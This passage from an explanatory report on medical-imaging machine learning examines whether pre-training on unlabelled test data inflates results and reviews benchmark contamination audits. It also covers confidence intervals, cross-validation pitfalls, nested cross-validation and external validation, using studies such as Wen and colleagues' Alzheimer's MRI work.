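To measure the effect of pre-training on test data, a researcher needs two networks that differ only in whose unlabelled data they saw. Dubey ran this experiment on 25 text-classification tasks. For each task, Dubey drew a training set of 50 or 100 labelled texts, a test set of 50 to 500 texts, and an extra set of unlabelled texts as large as the test set. Each comparison then involved three versions of a language model:

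1. The first had no further pre-training.
2. The second pre-trained on the extra texts.
3. The third pre-trained on the test texts, without their labels.

Dubey then trained all three versions on the same labelled texts and tested them on the same test set. The second version's lead over the first is the benefit of pre-training, and the third's lead over the second is the bias from using test texts. Dubey repeated this 20 to 100 times per task with new random samples, which required 81,000 fine-tuned copies of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. The table gives the averages over all 25 tasks, in percentage points.

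| Labelled training texts | Test texts | BERT, benefit | BERT, bias | GPT-2, benefit | GPT-2, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.1 | +0.19 | 3.8 | +0.18 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.9 | +0.18 | 4.1 | +0.11 |
| 50 | 200 | 3.9 | −0.39 | 4.4 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 500 | 3.5 | +0.48 | 4.6 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.2 | −0.08 | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1 | −0.37 | 2.5 | +0.03 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.1 | +0.33 | 6.3 | −0.01 |
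| 100 | 500 | 6.1 | −0.16 | 3.9 | −0.21 |

Pre-training improved results by 2.2 to 6.3 points, but whether the texts came from the test set made little difference. Seven of the 16 biases are positive and nine are negative, and their average is close to zero. A model that had learned nothing from pre-training would also show no bias, so the improvement is an important check.

An average over tasks could hide inflation in some of them, so Dubey looked at each task separately. The average bias was positive in 12 tasks and negative in 13, and always smaller than one point. Some tasks had a bias of three points or more in particular configurations, but only with BERT, whose results varied more from run to run. These larger biases showed no consistent pattern across sample sizes.

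Dubey also tried to induce inflated scores by pre-training GPT-2 for two passes instead of one. The model fitted the unlabelled texts more closely and became worse at classification, a sign of overfitting. It did equally badly whether it had overfitted to the test texts or to the extra ones. Dubey also found no evidence of inflated scores in an experiment with Mistral 7B, a larger model that classified texts from instructions alone.

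### From short texts to 3D scans

Dubey's training and test sets are about as small as those in brain imaging, so the result is more relevant here than most findings on text. But brain scans differ from text in other ways that could matter.

The text models were pre-trained on each test text once or twice, whereas Pang and colleagues pre-trained their brain encoders for 100 epochs and Ergün and colleagues for 300. A network trained on the same scan hundreds of times has far more opportunity to memorise it.

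BERT and GPT-2 had also already been trained on large general text collections, so a few hundred test texts could change them only slightly. An autoencoder that starts from random weights and trains on 500 people, 100 of whom are test subjects, gets a fifth of its training data from the test set. The share is much smaller for a large foundation model, so Dubey's result is easier to apply there.

A brain scan is also much bigger than a short text. The volumes that Wen and colleagues used have over six million voxels each, and Moscovich and Rosset say that small samples with many measurements are the setting that most needs further study. One person may also have several scans, so an experiment on scans has to include either all of a person's scans in pre-training or none of them.

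Comparing encoders pre-trained with and without the test subjects would also take many repeats. Suppose the test set has 200 people and, as in an earlier example, one final network is right and the other wrong for 8% of them. The difference in accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.08 / 200), or two percentage points. Detecting a bias of half a point would require a standard error of about a quarter of a point, which takes 64 independent repeats with two pre-trained encoders each, or 128 encoders in total.

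### A brain-MRI study that reran without the overlap

In a smaller comparison of this kind, Pang and colleagues checked the file paths of their 20,000 pre-training scans against the files in their downstream tasks. The pre-training data included 37 of the 235 scans (15.7%) for classifying mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and 312 of the 3,578 scans (8.7%) for predicting age. They found no shared files for their two brain-tumour tasks.

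They published these counts and kept the scans in their main analysis, noting that pre-training had used no labels, fold assignments or test results. They also repeated the pre-training without the 37 scans and reran part of the MCI experiment. In each case they froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output. "Light" preprocessing standardises a scan's orientation and brightness. "Heavy" preprocessing also removes the skull from the image, aligns the brain with a template and corrects uneven brightness.

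| Pre-training method | Pre-training scans | MCI scans | AUC with the 37 scans | AUC without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent prediction | Light | Light | 0.676 | 0.664 | −0.012 |
| Latent prediction | Light | Heavy | 0.729 | 0.721 | −0.008 |
| Latent prediction | Heavy | Light | 0.638 | 0.605 | −0.033 |
| Latent prediction | Heavy | Heavy | 0.753 | 0.697 | −0.057 |
| Masked autoencoder | Light | Light | 0.679 | 0.626 | −0.053 |
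| Masked autoencoder | Light | Heavy | 0.733 | 0.761 | +0.028 |
| Masked autoencoder | Heavy | Light | 0.657 | 0.659 | +0.002 |
| Masked autoencoder | Heavy | Heavy | 0.746 | 0.753 | +0.007 |

The AUC fell in five comparisons and rose in three, with an average change of −0.016. An average drop is what we would expect if the overlap had inflated the scores, but the evidence is weak. The eight comparisons come from only four pairs of encoders, and an AUC of about 0.7 on 235 scans has a standard error of about 0.03. Pang and colleagues also pre-trained each encoder with a single random seed, so the differences could come from retraining alone.

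The largest drop, 0.057 in overall AUC, is hard to explain by exposure. If the 37 scans are spread evenly over people with and without MCI, only about 29% of the pairs that the AUC compares include at least one of them. Removing the exposure would have had to lower the AUC among those pairs by about 0.20.

The drop could also be due to selection. That encoder had the highest score of the 12 that Pang and colleagues compared in this way, and the best of 12 scores tends to fall on a second attempt. Its lead over the strongest outside model, which scored 0.691, shrank from 0.062 to 0.006. A masked autoencoder pre-trained without the 37 scans still led that model by 0.062, so their claim that their encoders are competitive doesn't depend on the overlap.

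File matching can miss shared patients, which is a greater concern for the tumour tasks. The pre-training data include 1,027 scans from a collection labelled BraTS-GEN, and the tumour-outlining task uses two other BraTS collections that may include some of the same patients.

### When exposed images are easier than unexposed ones

Most teams can't pre-train a large model again, but an auditor can split the test set into images the model has seen and images it hasn't, and compare the model's accuracy on each. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* for models that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. Most of the training sets and benchmarks in this field draw on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas.

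One widely used training set included 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark and 100% of those in another. It also included 83.1% of the patients in the test set that its own developers released with it.

The models had trained on these slides together with questions, answers or descriptions, so they had seen labelled images. Zhang and colleagues ran one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on the first benchmark and compared its performance on patients in its training data with its performance on the rest.

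| Subset | Accuracy, exposed | Accuracy, unexposed | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% (n = 78) | 64.3% (n = 14) | 7.5 points | 14 points |
| Uterine cancer | 67.4% (n = 190) | 61.1% (n = 36) | 6.3 points | 9 points |
| Uterine and colon cancer | 65.9% (n = 325) | 62.1% (n = 58) | 3.8 points | 7 points |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% (n = 233) | 61.4% (n = 44) | 3.4 points | 8 points |

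The standard errors, calculated from the earlier formula, are larger than the gaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of the effect's size is imprecise, but rely on the gap being positive in all four subsets, which they call independent. The third subset includes the second, so the four are not independent. The gaps are compatible with both substantial inflation and no inflation.

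Even a precise gap would be hard to interpret, because the exposed images may be easier. The people who built the training set may have preferred clear slides, common tumours or patients with detailed reports. Comparing models on different benchmarks has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues note that the highest published accuracies come from heavily exposed models. But on that first benchmark, SlideChat had no detected patient overlap and scored 81.2%, close to WSI-LLaVA's published 82.5%. PathGen-LLaVA scored 46.5% with an overlap of 94.3%.

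A control model that has seen none of the images helps to separate exposure from difficulty:

effect of exposure = (gap for the exposed model) − (gap for the control model)

If the exposed images are easier for all models, the control model will have a gap too, and the subtraction removes it. This assumes that the images would be equally easy for both models without the exposure.

### Near matches and false alarms in medical question benchmarks

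*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* includes such a control. It compared the images in three benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from published medical papers, a collection that many open models train on. In one benchmark, SLAKE, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match, but a stricter comparison method reduced this to 4.2%.

Only 20 distinct images had a match under either method, but exposure looks widespread because the benchmark reuses images for many questions. The researchers inspected all 20 matches and found at most one copy. The others were pairs showing the same view of different patients, such as two chest X-rays taken from the front. The training data probably included similar images, but there was little sign that it included these.

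The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answers. They compared the 247 questions whose images had a close match to the other 814. As a control, they used BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions.

| Model | Gap in log-probability per token | Gap minus BLIP-2's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.27 | +0.24 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +0.03 | 0.00 |
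| InternVL3 | −0.14 | −0.17 |
| CheXagent | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| BLIP-2 (control) | +0.03 | – |

Two models did better on the questions with matched images and two did worse, so the similarity to published figures gave no consistent advantage.

The control also showed that two detectors were faulty. One flags questions whose answers are far more predictable for one model than for the others, and it flagged about 24% of the SLAKE questions for both CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. The other compares each model's 25 most predictable questions. These two models had the same 25, although the overlap expected by chance is less than one question. The researchers first took this as a sign of shared training data, but withdrew that interpretation when BLIP-2 produced the same patterns. Models differ in overall confidence, and a few models with low scores can make all the others look as if they had seen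 the answers.

The question-order test described earlier worked better. On a public copy of the OmniMedVQA benchmark, it flagged all five models under study but not BLIP-2. This suggests that the five had trained on that copy, but it doesn't show how much doing so raised their accuracy. The public copy is labelled as training data, so developers could have used it without breaking any rule.

### Brain recordings and retinal images

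*NeurDuo-EEG* checked the pre-training data of its own model and six others against five EEG test datasets. It found two cases in which a test dataset appeared in a model's pre-training data. It counted these separately from recordings that were merely similar to the test data, which it regards as an ordinary part of pre-training.

One model, LaBraM, was pre-trained without labels on a public dataset of responses to errors, and its pre-training data most likely included the recordings of all ten test subjects. It still scored lower on those recordings than a simple classifier with no pre-training, which had an AUC of 0.623.

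The other model, BIOT, had trained on epilepsy recordings with the seizures marked. Its training data included 20 of the 24 patient folders in the test dataset and 88.6% of the test segments. BIOT also did poorly. None of the previously published pre-trained models had an area under the precision–recall curve above 0.208, compared with 0.285 for the best classical method and 0.471 for the new model. This measure is more informative than accuracy when seizures are rare.

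Low scores don't rule out an effect of exposure, since both models might have done even worse without it. BIOT's developers have released a version without the overlap. Testing both versions would have given a rough estimate of the inflation, although they were trained on different amounts of data. In both cases the exposed model was a competitor, so exposure can't explain the new model's lead.

*Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* (Zoellin, Merk and György, 2026) ranked 34 encoders on 39 tasks with images of the eye. Several encoders had been pre-trained on datasets that the benchmark also uses, so the researchers planned two further rankings. One leaves out every dataset known to be in any encoder's pre-training data. The other keeps only datasets that require a person to approve access, because web scraping is unlikely to have captured them.

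Ranking encoders within each task avoids much of the problem with difficulty, because they all classify the same images. Removing tasks can still change the ranking for other reasons, for example if the remaining tasks involve different diseases. In the full benchmark, encoders pre-trained on retinal images had no consistent advantage, and the best overall was Virchow, which was pre-trained on pathology slides. Any benefit other encoders got from seeing the test images was too small to put them ahead of Virchow.

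### Which exposures to exclude

In controlled experiments, exposing a model to test scans together with their diagnoses has repeatedly inflated results by large amounts, including the 25 to 47 points from slice-level splits described earlier. A team has to exclude this exposure, including when it comes from supervised pre-training on a related diagnosis or from reports that state the diagnosis.

The best experiment on pre-training with unlabelled test data used text and found no consistent inflation. The small comparison on brain MRI could not distinguish an effect from noise. Wen and colleagues, who kept held-out subjects out of their own autoencoders, judged that splitting the data only after autoencoder pre-training probably does less harm than putting one person's images in two sets. They did not measure this, but later evidence fits their judgement. Excluding unlabelled test scans is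 mainly a precaution. The gene-activity results show that inflation is possible, and it is more likely with few people and many measurements, which is typical of brain imaging.

If a team can't set aside its test subjects before pre-training, it can count the people, as well as the files, that appear in both the pre-training data and the test set. It can then report its results with and without those people, and treat a small lead over a model with no overlap as unproven.

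Other patients from the same hospital can stay in the pre-training data if the network is meant for use there. Studies often lack evidence that a network works elsewhere. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation in only 173 of 705 studies.

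## How should scarce scans be divided between tuning and testing?

The main objection to a held-out test set is that it leaves less data for training. If a team has brain scans from 300 diagnosed people and sets 100 of them aside, its network trains on a third fewer scans. Even then, if the network classifies 85 of the 100 correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anything from 78% to 92%, which is too wide a range to tell whether the network is mediocre or very good.

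### How many people a test needs

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests on new groups of patients, it would contain the true accuracy 95% of the time. The usual approximation extends about two standard errors in each direction:

95% interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people tested. To find the number needed for an interval of ±w, a team can turn the formula round:

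n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

| People tested | Interval at accuracy 0.85 | Interval at accuracy 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | ±0.12 | ±0.17 |
| 100 | ±0.07 | ±0.10 |
| 200 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 |
| 500 | ±0.03 | ±0.04 |
| 1,225 | ±0.02 | ±0.03 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many people. With 200 people in their ADNI test set, Wen and colleagues could measure an accuracy of 0.85 to within about five points. To measure it to within two points, they would have needed 1,225 people, nearly twice as many as they had in their AD and CN groups combined.

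The approximation is unreliable when the test set is small and accuracy is close to 100%. If a network classifies 20 out of 20 people correctly, the formula gives an interval of ±0, as if the accuracy were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 84% to 100%.

For balanced accuracy, the precision depends mostly on the smaller group:

standard error = ½ × √(s₁(1 − s₁) / n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂) / n₂)

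Each s is the accuracy within one class, and each n is the number of people in that class. AIBL has 76 people with AD and 429 cognitively normal people, so an accuracy of 85% in each group gives an interval of ±0.044. Two equal groups totaling 260 people would give about the same interval with 245 fewer people.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, compared several ways of calculating confidence intervals on 24 imaging tasks. They call a method reliable if its 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. Reliability required from a few dozen to several thousand cases, depending on the task, the metric and the method. It required more cases for scores averaged over classes than for scores that pool all cases.

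In all these formulas n counts people, even if the network classifies slices, because its errors on one person's slices tend to go together. With 129 slices each, 200 people supply 25,800 slices, and putting that number into the formula would give an absurdly narrow interval of ±0.004. A common correction is:

effective number = (people × slices per person) / (1 + (slices per person − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the network's errors on two slices from the same person. If ρ is 0.9, the 25,800 slices provide about as much information as 222 independent cases.

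### Comparing two models on the same people

A team often wants to know which of two models is better, and this takes fewer people than measuring each accuracy separately. If both models classify the same test subjects, they share most of their luck, and only the people on whom exactly one model is right affect the comparison. If they make up a share d of the test set, and the lead is small, then:

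95% interval for the lead ≈ lead ± 1.96 × √(d / n)

With 200 people and d = 8%, the interval is ±0.04. If each model had its own test set of 200 people, the interval would be ±0.07.

Most published leads are much smaller than that. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Among the classification papers, the median lead of the best method over the runner-up was 0.01 in accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images. More than 80% of all the papers claimed to beat earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

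For 43 classification papers that gave enough detail, the researchers calculated the probability that the runner-up was really at least as good as the winner, given the published scores. A value of 50% would make the ranking no better than a coin toss. The probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers and above 30% in 58% of them. The researchers estimate that a test set would need at least eight times the median size, or about 4,000 images, to support a lead of 0.01. The formula above gives a similar number if exactly one of the two models is right on about 10% of the images.

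These probabilities depend on how often both models are right about the same image, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, the median for five different networks on 12 other tasks. Two variants of one design probably agree more often, which would make a small lead more trustworthy, but the conclusion held when the researchers assumed 83%. Counting images rather than patients makes the published evidence look stronger than it is when some patients contributed several images.

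Papers on segmentation, where a network outlines an organ or lesion, did somewhat better, although their median test set had only 62 images. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 53% of them. An outline can be slightly or badly wrong, so each scan provides more information than a single right or wrong diagnosis. But Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues found in *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) that only one of 221 segmentation papers from the same meeting reported confidence intervals.

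### Why cross-validation is less precise than it looks

Cross-validation uses everyone's scans for both training and testing, in different rounds, but its error bars are wider than you would expect from the number of people. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) compared cross-validated accuracies with the same methods' accuracies on separate data, using both brain scans and simulations.

| Sample size | Typical error of the cross-validated accuracy |
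|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

These are 90% ranges, which leave out 5% of results at each end, so 95% intervals would be wider. For 100 independent cases and an accuracy of 75%, the simple formula gives a 90% range of only ±7 points. The rest of the width comes from correlations between brain scans and from training, because a different sample would also have produced a different model. The median sample size was 89 in the 642 brain-imaging studies that Varoquaux collected from earlier reviews and a literature search.

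Researchers often use the spread of scores across folds as an error bar. This understates the uncertainty because the folds share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, intervals calculated this way were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

Small samples also make researchers more likely to choose an analysis that scored well by chance. Varoquaux took one person's brain recordings and reversed the labels in half the sessions, so that no method should have scored above 50%. Almost 50 standard analyses scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions, but some reached 71% on subsets of four.

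The dependence between folds also undermines comparisons between models. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, looked at 210 studies in high-impact journals that had used a statistical test to compare models on cross-validation results. In 204 of them (97%), the test treated the folds as independent.

To see how much this matters, the researchers made pairs of models that were equally good by design. They copied a dataset, scrambled the same share of labels at random in each copy, and trained the same algorithm on both. A valid test should find a significant difference 5% of the time. The usual tests found one 19% of the time after a single ten-fold cross-validation. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times raised this to 77%, because repetition gave the tests more numbers without adding any people.

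Zeng and colleagues propose a test that repeatedly splits the people into two halves and cross-validates within each half. Because nobody is in both halves, comparing their results shows how much chance contributes. However, each model learns from less than half of the data, which is a serious drawback for a small study. For small studies, they suggest an older corrected t-test, although it did not control false positives in all their simulations.

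### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Ordinary cross-validation gives an inflated score if the researcher also uses it to choose the settings. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings again in every round, using only that round's training scans.

1. The team divides the 500 people into five outer folds of 100 and puts one fold aside.
2. It divides the other 400 into five inner folds of 80. For each of the 20 settings, it trains five networks, each on four inner folds, scores each on the remaining one, and averages the five scores.
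3. It picks the setting with the best average and trains a new network with it on all 400 people. If the network uses early stopping, some of the 400 have to serve as validation subjects.
4. It scores this network once on the 100 people it put aside.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 for the other outer folds and averages the five outer scores.

The outer scores don't influence the choice of settings, which is why Varma and Simon found almost no bias in the simulations described earlier. But tuning may select different settings in the five rounds, for example a dropout rate of 0.5 in three rounds and 0.3 in the other two. The average score therefore estimates how well the tuning procedure performs when applied to about 400 people from this population, rather than how well any one network performs.

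To get a network that a hospital could use, the team runs steps 2 and 3 again on all 500 people. Nobody has tested this final network, so a training run that went wrong would go unnoticed. The outer average is a reasonable guess at its accuracy, though probably slightly too low, because the final network learns from more people than the networks behind that average did.

The cost is the main reason deep-learning teams avoid the method:

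networks to train = outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1)

In this example, nested cross-validation trains 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 networks, and the final run adds another 101. Tuning by ordinary cross-validation and testing once on a separate set takes 101 in total. If one network takes ten hours to train, the 505 networks take about 210 days on a single processor. Pre-training adds more computation, because each of the 25 inner and five outer training sets strictly needs its own encoder. Wen and colleagues used nested cross-validation only for their SVM. They ran ordinary cross-validation of their CNNs only once because they lacked the computing time to repeat it.

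Nested cross-validation also protects only against choices that the program makes. Suppose the outer average is 0.78, and the researcher then adds stronger augmentation to the search and gets 0.81. The researcher has now chosen between two procedures by their outer scores, and no further loop corrects for that choice. No fresh people are left to test on either, because everyone in the dataset has already been a test subject. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of machine learning models*, describe such adjustments outside the loop as a common reason why internal results are too optimistic. Another is preparing the scans with a template made from everyone in the study, including the test subjects.

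### Which arrangement suits which study

A single concealed test set is the only one of these arrangements that tests the finished network and still lets researchers use their judgement during development. They can look at failed cases, redraw the architecture and change the cropping for months without biasing the test, as long as somebody else holds the test diagnoses. The statistics are also simpler because each person is tested once, by fixed networks, so ordinary confidence intervals and paired tests are valid. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but advise against a single split for small samples, because the result can depend heavily on who happens to be in the test set.

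With 100 people in total, a test set of 20 would give an interval of roughly ±0.16 at an accuracy of 0.85. Nested cross-validation tests all 100, so it is more informative even with an error of ten points or more. It works best when the model trains quickly and a program can run the whole search without human intervention.

An external test set uses none of the team's own scans, and it can show that a network has learned something specific to one study. *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) recommends drawing it from the population in which doctors will use the model, with the same measurements and the same definition of the disease. Few teams have such data or use them. According to Gallitto and colleagues, around 10% of predictive modelling studies include external validation. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) put the figure below 4% for machine-learning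 studies in leading medical informatics journals.

Researchers nearly always design deep networks partly by hand, and the inner loop of nested cross-validation can't reproduce those manual choices, so a concealed test set is usually better for a dataset of several hundred people or more. The team can still tune by cross-validation within the remaining data, as Wen and colleagues did. With fewer people, a simple model with an automatic search and nested cross-validation will usually give a more believable result than a hand-tuned network with 20 test subjects. An external set is worth adding in either case, but it can't replace the internal test, because a low external score alone doesn't show whether the model was overfitted or the patients were different.

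### Deciding when to stop tuning

Most teams follow habit and use 80% of the people for development and 20% for testing. Gallitto and colleagues argue that the best split depends on how quickly the model improves with more data, which nobody knows at the start. They propose choosing the split while the study is still recruiting.

In their design, the team retrains and tunes the model after, say, every ten new participants. Before starting, it sets a minimum number of people for development. Once the study has passed that minimum, development ends as soon as one of these conditions holds:

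- The number of people still to be recruited has fallen to the minimum reserved for validation.
- The learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the number of training subjects, suggests that further recruits would improve the model by less than a chosen amount.
- The remaining recruits would give the validation no more than a chosen chance, such as 80%, of showing that the model beats guessing.

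The team then publishes the model, with all its weights and processing steps, as what the researchers call a registered model. Everyone recruited afterwards is a test subject. The decision to stop development uses only the development data, so a lucky test result can't influence it. Since the test subjects are scanned only after the model is public, readers don't have to take the team's word that it didn't look at the test data during development.

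In ordinary preregistration, researchers fix their analysis before they see any data. This suits deep learning badly because researchers choose most settings during tuning. Registering the finished model instead leaves them free to tune it. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) tried an earlier form of preregistration with a group of researchers and found that several might have reported biased accuracies without it. A team working with existing data can get part of the benefit by publishing a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026), a study of models for gene activity, published fingerprints of its labels and data split and ran the final test once.

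Gallitto and colleagues tried their stopping rule on four existing datasets with more than 3,000 people in total, three of brain scans and one of breast-tumour cells. They simulated studies of many sizes and compared the rule with fixed splits. The rule kept up to 79% of the people for validation in small studies and 8% or less in large ones. The resulting models were about as accurate as with an 80/20 split, but in small studies the 80/20 split often left too few people to show that the model worked. A 90/10 split had this problem very often, and its models were only slightly more accurate. At least for these models, this weakens the objection that test sets leave too little data for training.

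However, all the models were linear and could be retrained in seconds. Retuning a deep network after every ten participants would take far more computing time, and deep networks may gain more from extra data. The validation participants also came from the same datasets as the development participants, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would perform on data from elsewhere.

A good model can also meet the 80% condition with too few test subjects to measure its accuracy precisely. A network with an accuracy of 0.65 needs about 85 test subjects to have an 80% chance of beating a coin toss at the usual significance level. A network with an accuracy of 0.85 needs only about 14, which would give a confidence interval of nearly ±0.19. A team that wants to know how accurate its network is, not just whether it beats chance, should stop tuning while there are still just enough people left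 to give the interval it needs. Gallitto and colleagues mention this option but did not test it.

### What an internal test cannot show

Even a large, perfectly concealed test set measures performance only on people like those in the study it came from. Wen and colleagues' results on AIBL and OASIS show how much this limitation can matter. All the networks were trained on ADNI, and their balanced accuracies for AD against CN on the ADNI test set were 0.74 to 0.89.

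| Method | Training scans | AD vs CN, AIBL | AD vs CN, OASIS | sMCI vs pMCI, AIBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain CNN | First visits | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Whole-brain CNN | All visits | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Hippocampus CNN | First visits | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Hippocampus CNN | All visits | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Patch CNNs | First visits | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Patch CNNs | All visits | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
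| Slice CNN | First visits | 0.76 | 0.65 | – |
| Slice CNN | All visits | 0.73 | 0.61 | – |
| SVM | First visits | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| SVM | All visits | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.68 |

When distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from cognitively normal people, the models scored on average about one point lower on AIBL than on ADNI. AIBL recruits and diagnoses people in much the same way as ADNI and scans them with similar settings. On OASIS, the same models lost 15 points on average. Only 154 people remained in OASIS after quality checks, so each score has an interval of about ±7 points, but sampling error can't explain the drop.

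Validation overfitting can't explain the poor results on OASIS either, since the models did well on new people from ADNI. Wen and colleagues had said beforehand that they did not expect good results on OASIS, and they suspect its broader definition of AD, which includes anyone with a dementia rating above zero. Of OASIS's 78 "AD" participants, 56 (72%) had the lowest rating above zero, compared with 48% in ADNI and 41% in AIBL. When a network classifies such a person as normal, the mismatch may be due more to the OASIS definition than to a misreading of the scan. Under the recommendation in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, OASIS would not qualify as an external test of these models, because it defines the disease differently.

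The labels may explain only part of the OASIS result, because OASIS also used different scanning settings and 82% of its healthy participants were women, compared with 52% in ADNI. The scores alone can't separate these causes. How much they matter depends on where the network will be used, and *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) builds its method on that distinction. The OASIS result is mainly a warning about very mild cases for a memory clinic that diagnoses people as ADNI does, but it is the best available estimate for a clinic whose patients and diagnoses resemble those in OASIS, and a score around 0.70 is poor.

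On the harder task of telling stable from progressive MCI, the models scored 0.69 to 0.76 on ADNI but 0.44 to 0.68 on AIBL, where they averaged 0.57. Wen and colleagues call this very poor and suggest age as a reason, since the AIBL participants with MCI were about four years older. But only 33 people in AIBL qualified, 13 stable and 20 progressive, which gives an interval of about ±0.17. A score of 0.57 is therefore compatible with both guessing and the 0.73 that one of the whole-brain networks scored on ADNI. All eight models did worse on AIBL, but they were tested on the same 33 people, so their results aren't independent evidence. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 100 people with MCI followed for three years.
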